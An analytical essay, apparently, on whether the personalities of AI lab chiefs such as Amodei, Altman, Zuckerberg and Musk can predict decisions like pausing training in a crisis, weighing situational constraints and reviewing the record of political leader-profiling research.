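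A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. Its original design also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major board actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust gives them no stake in the company's profits, and they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). So the trustees could not order Amodei to halt a training run. They could elect directors who would dismiss him if he refused, but that would be slow.

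Even the trust's majority has been weaker than it looked. In early October, before the share sale, one of its four seats on the seven-member board was empty. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Amodei could therefore have decided a tied vote on a pause. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

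Money constrains Amodei more than votes do. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion, against $131 billion in cash. The company can keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, so a week or two would do little harm. But if the pause lasted a year, Anthropic would be paying for training computers it wasn't using for training, while customers moved to newer models.

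The law gives Amodei some help. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance investors' interests against a wider good, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* notes. If shareholders sued directors for approving an expensive pause, the directors could cite that duty in their defense.

**Google DeepMind.** Hassabis runs one part of Alphabet and answers to its chief executive, who can overrule him on both pausing and releasing. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Hassabis's interviews are therefore evidence of what he would recommend. An analyst would also need to know how often Alphabet takes his advice when it is expensive, and outsiders see very little of that.

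Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Musk has extra voting power at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Of the AI labs, Meta and xAI most resemble the autocracies without parties or legislatures in Jones and Olken's study. The comparison is loose, because a chief executive can't stop employees from joining a rival. But if personality matters because leaders have discretion, Zuckerberg and Musk are the leaders most worth profiling, although Altman and Amodei get more attention when outsiders discuss pauses.

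### Whether a crisis frees a leader

Supporters of profiling can accept most of this but reply that it describes ordinary times. A crisis has little precedent and may leave no time to call a board meeting. Greenstein expected personality to matter most in conditions close to these. The trustees' power to elect new directors would not help in the first hours after a model escapes, and a leader who stopped everything immediately would have made the decision before the board could consider it.

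Those who favor situational explanations reply that a crisis also draws in people who usually leave the chief executive alone. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Altman's wishes did not change during the crisis, so a profile of him would have helped little in forecasting either his firing or his return. The directors had less discretion than their legal powers suggested, because they could dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff.

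Governments also get involved quickly. On 29 September 2026, nine days after the OpenAI incident, Trump met AI executives, including Amodei and Zuckerberg, at the White House. The executives seem to expect more government involvement. Herbst cites an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. They hope to influence the rules that politicians would then seek. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable.

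The person and the office could each matter more at different stages of the same crisis. At OpenAI, a written rule governs the first half hour. The chief executive probably has the most freedom over the next few days, before directors, investors and officials have the facts and agree on what they want, and less after that. If so, a leader's profile would help more in predicting whether a lab widens a pause in the first week than in predicting how long the pause lasts.

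### Two leaders under the same pressure

The two views give different forecasts when two leaders face the same problem at the same time. Suppose a profiler gives Altman a 70% chance of pausing and Amodei a 30% chance. If the decisions are independent, the profiler should expect them to split 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A situational forecaster may not know how the companies will respond to the pressure, but will expect both to respond the same way. This forecaster might give a 55% chance that both pause, a 35% chance that neither does and only a 10% chance of a split.

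The situational forecaster gives a 90% chance that two labs under the same pressure will do the same thing, and the profiler gives 42%. If the labs do the same thing, the evidence favours the situational forecaster by about two to one. If they act differently, it favours the profiler by nearly six to one. A handful of such cases could change opinion substantially, provided that the labs really were under the same pressure. In August 2026 they were not, because the Hugging Face break-in had happened to OpenAI.

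A government order that reached every lab on the same day would be a much fairer test. A forecaster who emphasizes the situation would expect the labs to respond similarly, apart from differences that their finances and contracts explain. One who emphasizes leaders' discretion would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to stay fairly close together, and any surprise to come from Meta or xAI.

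## What distorts a profile

Profiling a chief executive who can decide alone, as Zuckerberg and Musk apparently can, is worthwhile only if the evidence about him is sound. The first dispute among forecasters is whether leaders' public words match their private beliefs. It affects nearly every method, because most of the evidence is what leaders say in public.

Researchers can test whether a leader's public statements match the private ones only when somebody has recorded the private conversations and later released them. John F. Kennedy installed a secret taping system in the White House in the summer of 1962 to record meetings he thought important, probably for use in his memoirs, according to Rotunda's *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*. The system was running during the Cuban missile crisis that October, so scholars can compare what he told the country with what he told his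 advisers.

### Kennedy, Saddam and Thatcher in private

*The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) applied the Verbs in Context System to Kennedy's public statements and to newly available records of the crisis. It found that Kennedy was belligerent in private at first. On 16 October, the first day of the crisis, he told his advisers that the United States was going to "take out these missiles". Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. In between, he said nothing in public about the missiles, so an outside analyst had no statement to score.

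The political scientist Jonathan Renshon got a more reassuring result in 2009 when he compared Kennedy's official speeches from the summer of 1962 with transcripts of his private discussions from the same period. The two operational codes were "remarkably similar", as Kostoulas (2019) reports in *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher*.

Both findings can be right, because Renshon used material from before the crisis and Marfleet used material from during it. Kennedy's speeches may have been a good guide to his general view of the world but not to his first reaction to a shock. If so, speeches would be less useful for forecasting a leader's decisions in a crisis, though this is only one man and one crisis.

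Matching scores for public and private statements would also not have revealed that Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey to help end the crisis. His administration denied that there had been a deal. A leader can sound equally cooperative in public and in private and still hide what he has agreed to do.

Saddam Hussein also recorded his meetings and telephone calls, and American forces found thousands of the recordings after the 2003 invasion. Researchers scored 58,000 words of his private talk and 330,000 words of his public speech on four measures, for his worldview as a whole and separately for the United States, Iran and Israel. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders, and he was hostile in both settings.

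Saddam's public and private scores differed mainly in conceptual complexity, which was below average in public and above average in private. Hermann's method uses this trait to help judge whether a leader is open to information, so an analyst who had only the speeches might have thought him less willing to listen than he was.

Kostoulas objects that a dictator may have less reason than an elected leader to manage his image. Lab leaders don't face voters, but they are probably closer to elected politicians than to Saddam in this respect, because they need investors' money and their researchers can leave for a rival.

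Private feelings can also be a worse guide to action than public words. Margaret Thatcher appeared calm and determined during the Falklands War of 1982, but in a private memoir written the following year she described anguish, guilt and worry. Someone who had known about the anguish at the time might have expected her to hesitate, yet she sent the fleet within days of the invasion.

### Which Soviet signals the White House believed

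In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied which signals changed American minds during the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened Western access to West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 documents: 10,715 public statements, 3,977 State Department cables that reported private statements, and 3,726 internal White House papers.

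They split the documents into 300-word passages and coded about 1,900 by hand. For each Soviet statement, they judged whether it expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, and for each White House passage, whether it showed concern about that willingness. They then trained a program on these judgements and had it classify the rest. They also added 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, most of them cases in which military convoys were stopped or held.

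In an analysis that counted only statements by high-ranking officials, one extra hostile act eventually raised the number of White House papers expressing worry by about 15% of the weekly average. An extra private threat raised it by about 8%, and an extra public threat by about 2%, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. After adjusting for elections, other disputes and the change of president, the increases were 12%, 5% and 3%.

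Public statements also varied more than private ones in how threatening they were. Katagiri and Min attribute this to the many audiences that public statements reach. In October 1973, for example, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve over a war in the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. A lab leader's warning about AI risk can cause the same confusion. A rival may take it as a request for rules that would hurt competitors, and an investor may take it as a boast about how powerful the product is.

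The Berlin results show what White House staff found convincing, but staff can be wrong, so the results don't show that Soviet officials were more sincere in private. Outsiders studying a lab still have good reason to give its actions more weight than its words, because a lab gives up much more by halting a training run than by expressing concern.

### What speechwriters do to the scores

*Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance* (Schafer, 2000), an overview of remote profiling, lists the connection between leaders and their advisers among the field's problems. A coder may attribute a speech to a president when an adviser chose most of its verbs. *Bill Clinton's operational code* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2000) compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks, including how each kind changed over time and after major political events. It concluded that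 spontaneous remarks were the better source, particularly for measuring personal predispositions.

Light editing can change a leader's score substantially. Suppose an executive makes 100 statements about her own company in interviews, 80 of them cooperative and 20 hostile, for an I-1 score of 0.60. Her staff then draft a speech on the same subjects and turn half of the hostile statements into friendly ones. Her score rises to 0.80, although her views have not changed. That rise of 0.20 is only slightly smaller than the gap of 0.25 between mainstream and rogue leaders in Dyson and Parent's data.

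An analyst can reduce the problem by scoring speeches and interviews separately and trusting the interviews more. But executives also rehearse for interviews. An answer repeated on ten podcasts is in effect a prepared speech, and an analyst who counts it ten times will be overconfident. Answers to follow-up questions are more useful because they are harder to prepare, though there are fewer of them.

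Unscripted words can also be a poor guide to policy. In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw from Berlin, but he had dropped the deadline by the following May. Katagiri and Min cite a historian's conclusion that his declaration was "ninety percent improvisation". Anyone who took it as a plan would have been wrong, though it may have revealed something about his temperament.

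The prepared text is the better evidence of a lab's formal commitments. Lawyers and directors have probably read it, so it is closer to what the lab is willing to be held to.

### Investors, recruits, regulators and rivals

The head of a frontier lab speaks to several groups that want to hear different things. Investors want growth, and many of the best researchers want a mission. Regulators want reassurance, but a leader who asks them for new rules has to convince them that the danger is real. Rivals listen for any sign that the company will slow down. When Amodei wrote in September 2026 that labs should slow down together, he was addressing all four groups.

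A claim that a leader makes to both investors and regulators is better evidence of belief than one the leader makes only to audiences that welcome it. A claim that hurts the speaker is stronger evidence still. Comparing audiences is difficult, though, because outsiders rarely hear what a chief executive tells investors or staff unless somebody leaks it.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, though many people suspect lab leaders of exaggerating the pace of AI progress to raise money. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) were furthest off, and they expected too little. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but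 by Todd's count the two companies were at $100 billion by July.

Todd's result is a good reason not to dismiss the leaders' predictions as sales talk. It is weaker evidence that they were sincere, since someone who exaggerated on purpose would also look honest if progress then sped up. The predictions were also about technology and the market, and a leader who is right about both can still break a promise about his own company.

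### Private messages from Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. The dispute made many private messages public. Some came out in court filings, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. Each side chose messages that helped its case, so the public messages are not a fair sample of what the founders said to one another.

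Public funding claims can distort a profile. In November 2015, Musk told his co-founders by email that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. When OpenAI launched publicly that December, it said that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

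OpenAI cites the email to show that Musk understood early on how much money the project would need. Musk also backed the figure by promising in the email to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Even so, he chose the number at least partly for its effect on the audience.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." Sutskever still thought sharing everything was right for the time being, and gave recruitment as a reason.

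OpenAI argues that this reply shows Musk accepted the plan. In his lawsuit, Musk argued that OpenAI had promised to develop its technology openly for the public's benefit but instead kept the details of GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons. One word is weak evidence of what Musk believed, but the exchange shows that at least one founder already considered full openness temporary, which nobody could have learned by scoring the announcement.

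The third set is about OpenAI's status as a nonprofit. In September 2017, talks about creating a for-profit company broke down over who would control it. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". That November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his private notes that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and converted three months later, the commitment would have been a lie. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

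Musk says the others deceived him into continuing his support. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's notes out of context, and that in 2017 Musk himself wanted a for-profit company under his control. The messages support parts of both accounts.

Altman's message was private, but he sent it to a donor who had just threatened to stop paying, so he had as much reason to choose his words carefully as he would have on a stage. Brockman's notes had no intended reader, so they are probably closer to what he thought, but people also use diaries to try out ideas they later reject. An analyst who obtains private messages should consider who was meant to read them, as they would consider the audience for a speech.

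### Two promises that companies changed

Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the American military. The principles included a list of applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new version in a joint statement, describing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

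Google's decision to drop its old list is weaker evidence about Hassabis than it may look. In 2018 he signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. The list covered more than that, so Google could drop it without Hassabis breaking his pledge. He put his name to the argument for dropping it, but executives may have to defend decisions they argued against, and nobody outside Google knows whether he wanted this one.

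In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training at Anthropic while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

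Pérez-Urbina scored Amodei's cautious 2023 remarks, which were about the original policy. Anthropic withdrew that policy's central commitment six months before it declined to pause in August 2026. Kaplan's explanation would have been a much better guide to that decision.

Neither change proves that the original promise was insincere. A leader may have meant it and changed his mind as rivals advanced, or he may have been overruled. A forecaster can conclude that competition can lead a lab to drop a written pledge without settling this question. But these two cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because people remember the pledges that companies drop. To estimate the rate, an analyst would need to save every version of every lab's commitments, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and count the ones that survived after they became hard to keep.

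### Text that a language model has edited

Software can now do some of a speechwriter's work. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) examined how editing by language models affects the clues a text gives to its author's traits. The researchers used student essays, Facebook posts, reactions to news articles and speeches in Congress, with the writers' traits known from questionnaires or public records. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrote each text to improve its grammar or to rephrase it. The researchers trained classifiers to predict traits from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten ones.

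Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell by 6% on average, but the classifiers still did no worse than chance. The drop varied by trait, with about 31% of the classifiers becoming significantly worse at predicting gender and 25% becoming worse at predicting empathy.

Simple word counts were less reliable. In the original essays, people who were more open to new experiences used more long words, but this link disappeared after rewriting. The link between neuroticism and negative emotional words remained after every rewrite. Some links appeared only after rewriting, such as one between an author's age and the use of "we". This matters for the operational code, in which "we" usually marks a statement about the speaker's own side, although Sourati and colleagues did not test that method.

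Rewriting also tended to make the classifiers judge writers as older, less empathetic and stronger in their moral values than they were. An executive who has a model polish his essays could therefore seem more principled than he would in his own words.

These were early models, and newer ones may preserve more or less of an author's style. An analyst could test this by having a current model edit essays that a leader published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then scoring both versions. The difference would show how much editing alone could change later scores, though only roughly, because outsiders don't know which model a leader uses or what he asks it to do. Using more text also helps, since editing did less damage in the study when the researchers combined all of an author's essays.

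### The profiler's own biases

An analyst's opinions can distort a profile even if the transcripts are perfect. Fixed scoring rules reduce this problem in the coding, but a person still chooses the texts and explains the results.

One common error is to explain conduct by character when the situation is enough to explain it. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real opinions on a scale from 10 to 70. Even students who knew that the writers had been told which side to take rated the pro-Castro essayists at about 44 and the anti-Castro essayists at about 23. An analyst who reads a safety statement drafted for a regulator may make the same mistake.

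The textbook *Political Psychology* describes whether to explain behavior by situations or by individuals as perhaps the leading division in its field. After examining psychological accounts of Lenin and Herbert Hoover, the critic Michael Parenti argues that psychologists have the causes backwards, because political and social forces shape family and childhood.

The remedy is to write down what any chief executive in the same position would probably do before reading the leader's file. Only departures from that prediction need a personal explanation. But an analyst can also invent a situational explanation for any decision after the fact, and leaders partly create their own situations. For example, Amodei's enormous computing commitments now constrain him, but he presumably helped make them.

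Hindsight affects which events an analyst thinks are worth studying. In August 1962, East German guards shot Peter Fechter as he tried to cross the Berlin Wall. Many histories of the Berlin Crisis leave him out, but Katagiri and Min found an enormous spike in the State Department cables after his death. An analyst who chose the key moments of the crisis from those histories would miss one that alarmed people at the time.

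An analyst can guard against this by saving documents and forecasts with their dates before anyone knows the outcome. For past events, a second person who does not know what happened could choose the material. Finding such a person is hardly possible for an event as famous as Altman's dismissal in 2023, and a file on it can reveal the outcome, just as a briefing for a simulated leader can.

Dislike can change how people see a leader's personality. In *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?*, Hyatt and colleagues (2018) asked Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's voters to rate Trump's personality. Clinton's voters rated him far less favorably than his own voters did. The two groups may have followed different news, which could explain part of the difference.

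A person's opinion on one subject can also influence their opinions on others. *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* studies this using opinion polls and an online experiment with invented candidates. Its author, Baron, describes how people who favour a party because of one issue, such as abortion, come to think its position on taxes also supports their choice. Similarly, an analyst who objects to OpenAI's for-profit conversion may start to see its incident reports as dishonest, and one who owns Anthropic shares may read Amodei's warnings more generously than Altman's.

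Analysts should disclose such interests. It also helps to have two people with opposite sympathies score the same passages, with the names removed, and then discuss where their scores differ. Even without names, people who follow the industry can often recognise Musk from a paragraph. If everyone on a team dislikes the same company, averaging their scores will preserve the bias.

A writer with generous access to a leader can make serious mistakes too. Walter Isaacson followed Musk for two years, then wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service had never been on there and that he had refused a request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected the account, saying he had misunderstood when the policy was set. The two versions would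 lead to quite different profiles, since Musk intervenes during an attack in one and declines to change an existing rule in the other.

Former colleagues know things a biographer may never learn, but several of them may be repeating one person's story. Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever, then a director, wrote a 52-page memo accusing him of a pattern of lying. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that most of the memo's screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, though that does not show that the accusations were false. But a profiler who treated Sutskever and Murati as independent witnesses would often have counted her account twice.

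The best protection is to trace every story to someone who was there, look for a document from the time, and ask the leader's side for its version. These checks still miss a lot. Some witnesses have signed agreements not to criticise their former employer, as many departing OpenAI staff did before the company released them in 2024, so an analyst can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence in the leader's favour.

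## Whether measured traits have predicted decisions

Even when a transcript is clean and two people agree on how to score it, the scores help a forecaster only if leaders with different scores later make different decisions. Forecasters disagree about whether this happens, partly because some of the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

In most studies, researchers score leaders whose decisions are already known and look for correlations between the scores and the decisions. Some will appear by chance. A researcher who compares eight traits with five outcomes calculates 40 correlations, and about two should pass the usual 5% significance test even if the traits make no difference. A better test is to derive a rule from one group of leaders and apply it to a different group. The best test, and by far the rarest, is a forecast published before the event, because the forecaster can't then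 change the theory to fit what happened.

### Scores and wars

*Explaining Foreign Policy Behavior Using the Personal Characteristics of Political Leaders* (Hermann, 1980) scored 45 heads of government on personal traits and compared the scores with their governments' behaviour abroad. Winter summarises this line of work in Post's 2003 book. The governments of nationalistic and distrustful leaders tended to express strong hostility towards other countries and to commit few resources abroad. Leaders with higher conceptual complexity were friendlier to other countries and got friendlier responses.

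With 45 leaders, a correlation of about 0.3 is enough to pass the significance test, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation between governments. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a leader with hostile neighbours has good reason to sound distrustful.

Winter's own work on American presidents partly avoids that problem, because he scores the first inaugural address, which a president gives before making any decisions in office. *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?* (Winter, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.55 between power imagery in these addresses and the country's entry into a war under that president. The correlation for achievement imagery was zero. Of the 32 correlations he lists between presidents' scores and various outcomes, eight were significant. Only one or two would be expected by chance, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. But a correlation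 of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, and a country that is already drifting towards war may elect presidents who talk about strength.

The political scientist Lloyd Etheredge came closer to testing a rule on new cases. In the early 1970s he gave personality tests to more than 200 American diplomats, officers and domestic policy specialists. The more dominant and competitive men were more likely to recommend force in hypothetical crises. He then studied real disagreements among presidents and their advisers between 1898 and 1968. Judges rated each man's personality from biographical extracts with the names removed, and the men they rated as dominant had usually argued for threats, intervention or war. Biographers know how their subjects' arguments turned out, which may have influenced what they wrote in the extracts. Even so, Etheredge found the same pattern in two different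 groups using two different methods, which few researchers in this field have done.

In *Presidential Leadership Style and the Political Use of Force* (2012), Jonathan Keller and Dennis Foster used Hermann's traits and found that presidents who strongly believed they could control events were more inclined to use force abroad when they were in trouble at home. A conditional finding like this is useful to a forecaster, but it again comes from fitting past data on a small number of presidents.

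Integrative complexity seems more promising for crises, because researchers can follow it from week to week. In 1977 Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock compared leaders' statements from the early stage and the climax of five international crises. Suedfeld and colleagues recount that complexity fell in the two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea) and held steady or rose in the three that ended peacefully (the Agadir incident of 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis). The change in complexity perfectly separated the wars from the peaceful outcomes, but with only five crises, random scores would rank the two wars lowest one time in ten.

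Later studies added cases. In United Nations speeches about the Middle East, complexity dropped shortly before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, but also in 1976, when no war followed. One study of Japanese documents found no decline in the months before Pearl Harbor. Another study, of nine surprise attacks including Pearl Harbor, found that the attackers' complexity generally fell between three months and a few weeks beforehand, while the victims' complexity rose. Suedfeld and colleagues suggest that analysts could monitor leaders' statements for these drops in real time. A drop might be useful even if the leader was only pretending to be inflexible, since such a pretence can also come before a fight.

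The timing of the measurement can reverse the forecast. *War Motives* gives Winter's results for nine paired crises, in which power imagery was higher when the crisis ended in war and affiliation imagery was higher when it ended in peace. Both differences were far too large to attribute to chance. But in two of the best-known crises, the communications between governments changed greatly over the weeks.

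| Crisis | Power minus affiliation, early | Power minus affiliation, late |
|---|---|---|
| July 1914 (Britain and Germany) | −8.33 | 3.33 |
| Cuba, 1962 (United States and Soviet Union) | 10.67 | −10.50 |

An analyst who scored only the early messages would have expected peace in 1914 and war over Cuba. The late messages would have suggested the correct outcome in both cases, but by then there was much less time to use a forecast.

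Complexity also didn't indicate which policy advisers favoured during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's hawks favoured an attack and his doves didn't, but researchers who scored both groups' public and private statements found no difference in complexity.

Analysts can also get different profiles of the same leader from the same method. White used Leadership Trait Analysis to profile Trump and found him closed to information and focused on the problem. Thiers and Wehner (2021), in *The Personality Traits of Populist Leaders and Their Foreign Policies*, used the same method to compare Trump with Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela. They found Trump open to information and focused on relationships.

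In a letter to their journal's editors, Thiers and Wehner say that some of the scores changed when they added more text. Reviewers had also questioned Trump's complexity score, which was high in the first version and fairly high in the second. Thiers and Wehner answered that a very complex thinker may be overwhelmed by information and decide badly. That is possible, but if a high score can account for both careful and erratic decisions, it won't help forecast which kind a leader will make.

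### The standard set by political experts

Forecasts published in advance still need a baseline for comparison, and Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) supplies one. Tetlock collected probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics for a living. On average, they did little better than assigning every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-read outsiders. People who explained everything with one big idea did worse than people who combined several.

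A personality theory is one big idea, and the people who use it are the kind of experts Tetlock tested. So there is no reason to assume that a psychologist's forecast is more accurate than predicting that a leader, or a country, will carry on as before.

The most famous successful prediction is in *The Presidential Character* (1972), in which the political scientist James David Barber sorted presidents by how much energy they put into the job and how much they enjoyed it. He classed Richard Nixon as "active-negative", a hard worker who got little pleasure from office, and warned that such presidents cling to a failing course. Nixon resigned two years later over Watergate. Dean (2004), who was Nixon's White House counsel, notes in *Predicting Presidential Performance* that Barber wrote long before Nixon's troubles had fully emerged. But Barber gave no probability or date, and he later put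 Jimmy Carter, who lost his bid for re-election by almost ten points, in his most favourable category, "active-positive".

### Bush and Gorbachev

In 1991 Winter, Hermann, Walker and the psychiatrist Walter Weintraub combined their methods to profile George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev. They described Bush as a peacemaker, concerned with development and not inclined to pursue political ends through violence. They also noted that he was impulsive and tended to react with defensive anger when threatened by someone he saw as unlike himself.

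Bush went to war with Saddam Hussein over Kuwait in January 1991. In a follow-up article, the four researchers argued that forecasts from personality have to be "conditionally hedged", in the if-then form that government profilers use. Winter writes in Post's book that Bush fought the war in ways consistent with his profile.

Bush went to war with Iraq, but relying on sanctions and negotiating would also have fit the profile. The researchers described him as both a peacemaker and prone to anger, and they did not say how serious a threat would have to be before his anger prevailed. They also published the profile in mid-1991, after the war had ended, so readers have to trust their account of what they had concluded beforehand. Even without the profile, anyone who expected Bush to act as he had in December 1989, when he invaded Panama, would have given war a fair chance.

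Walker, Schafer and Young later coded Bush's speeches for their 1999 study of four conflicts. They found his approach less cooperative than Clinton's and relatively inflexible, which is hard to reconcile with the 1991 view of him as a peacemaker, though by 1999 they knew about both wars.

Hermann's scores indicated that Gorbachev was a "developmental" leader, one who would use any help available to improve his country. Winter counts this as a striking confirmation of her model. The description fits Gorbachev's reforms, but they had already been under way for several years. Outsiders most needed to anticipate the attempted coup of August 1991 and the collapse of the Soviet Union that December, and Gorbachev's motives were little help in predicting either.

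Other forecasters did better without scoring any traits. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sovietologists' Record Mixed but CIA Nominee Is on the Money* (1991) credits Robert Gates, who was known in the Bush administration as a pessimist about Gorbachev. Alexander Yakovlev, who had been one of Gorbachev's closest aides, warned of a hard-line coup three days before it happened. His forecast was about Gorbachev's enemies, whom he knew personally. The newspaper also quotes an analyst who had just watched someone on television claim to have been right despite being wrong all along.

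### Bush and Gore in 2000

Immelman deserves credit for publishing his forecasts with dates. His research unit's *Election 2000 Reporters' Tipsheet* describes them as hypotheses to test against what happens. He used the checklist described earlier to score George W. Bush as outgoing and dominant, and Al Gore as conscientious and aloof. He then forecast both the election and how each man would govern.

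The most precise forecasts are in *Presidential Scholar Predicts Election Outcome* (2000), a press release from the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, and in the tipsheet's entry for election day. Most of the forecasts about governing come from *Putting the Candidates on the Couch*, an article published four days before the vote.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | How easy to score |
|---|---|---|---|
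| 1996 | Clinton would be "susceptible to scandal" in a second term | The House impeached him in 1998 | Loosely worded, and he had already faced several scandals |
| 18 August 2000 | Bush would win by at least ten points | Gore won the popular vote by half a point, and Bush won the presidency | Easy; wrong on the margin |
| 18 August 2000 | Gore would not get the usual rise in the polls from his convention | He got one | Fairly easy; wrong |
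| 3 November 2000 | Bush would avoid conflict and be reluctant to use force | He invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 | No threshold, but hard to square with Iraq |
| 3 November 2000 | Gore would be willing to intervene militarily | He never took office | Impossible |
| 3 November 2000 | Bush would be skilful at staying popular | Approval of about 90% in September 2001 and 25% in October 2008 | Depends on the date |
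| 7 November 2000 | Bush 51%, Gore 44% | Bush 47.9%, Gore 48.4% | Easy; wrong on the margin by 7.5 points |

Immelman had said since March 1999 that Gore would lose to Bush, and Gore did lose, narrowly. According to the tipsheet, the final projection left out the economy, which would probably shrink Bush's lead. But a forecaster who had no theory and called the race a tie would have missed the popular-vote margin by only half a point.

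The forecast about the use of force is the most relevant to crises. Immelman expected Bush to pursue diplomacy, mediation and consensus in foreign policy, and to tend to take a back seat. His failure to predict the war in Afghanistan is understandable, because nobody foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001, and almost any president would have used force there after them. Missing the Iraq war is harder to excuse, because Bush had much more choice about it. Immelman had warned that the profiles' implications for policy were "somewhat more speculative" than the profiles themselves.

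Immelman did better with less precise predictions. In *The Political Personalities of U.S. Presidential Candidates* (2000), he expected Bush to favour loyalty over competence in some appointments. Bush's critics would cite the Supreme Court nomination of Harriet Miers, his own White House lawyer, which he had to withdraw in 2005. But most presidents appoint some friends, and Immelman did not say how many would be unusual.

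A month after the vote, while the result was still in dispute, Immelman (2000) reviewed his own record in *Theories on personality pan out* and concluded that events had largely supported him. The column does not mention the double-digit victory or the 51–44 projection. It credits Bush with wiping out Gore's convention bounce, which Immelman had not expected.

Just before the 2000 election, news broke that police had arrested Bush for drunken driving in 1976. Immelman wrote at the time that Bush's charm would carry him through, but in December he wrote that concealing the arrest had quite possibly cost Bush the popular vote. He treated this as support for his earlier point about Bush's reliance on loyal friends. Two years later, in *Personality Profile Predicts President Bush's Midterm Election Gains* (2002), he presented the Republicans' success as another sign that the profile was right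 about Bush's popularity. Even an honest analyst with several loosely worded traits to choose from can find one that fits almost any news.

### Obama

Winter's profile of Barack Obama contains the clearest set of predictions from a motive score. Obama's inaugural address had 13.78 power images per thousand words, about two standard deviations above other presidents since 1901. Winter predicted from this score that historians would rate Obama highly, that many Americans would find him charismatic, that he would enjoy the job, and that the United States might become involved in another war.

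Historians surveyed by the broadcaster C-SPAN ranked Obama 12th among presidents in 2017 and 10th in 2021, so the first prediction seems to have been right. After seeing how strongly some voters disliked Obama, Winter softened the second prediction before publication to say that people tend to love or hate a power-motivated leader. He did not say how to measure the president's enjoyment.

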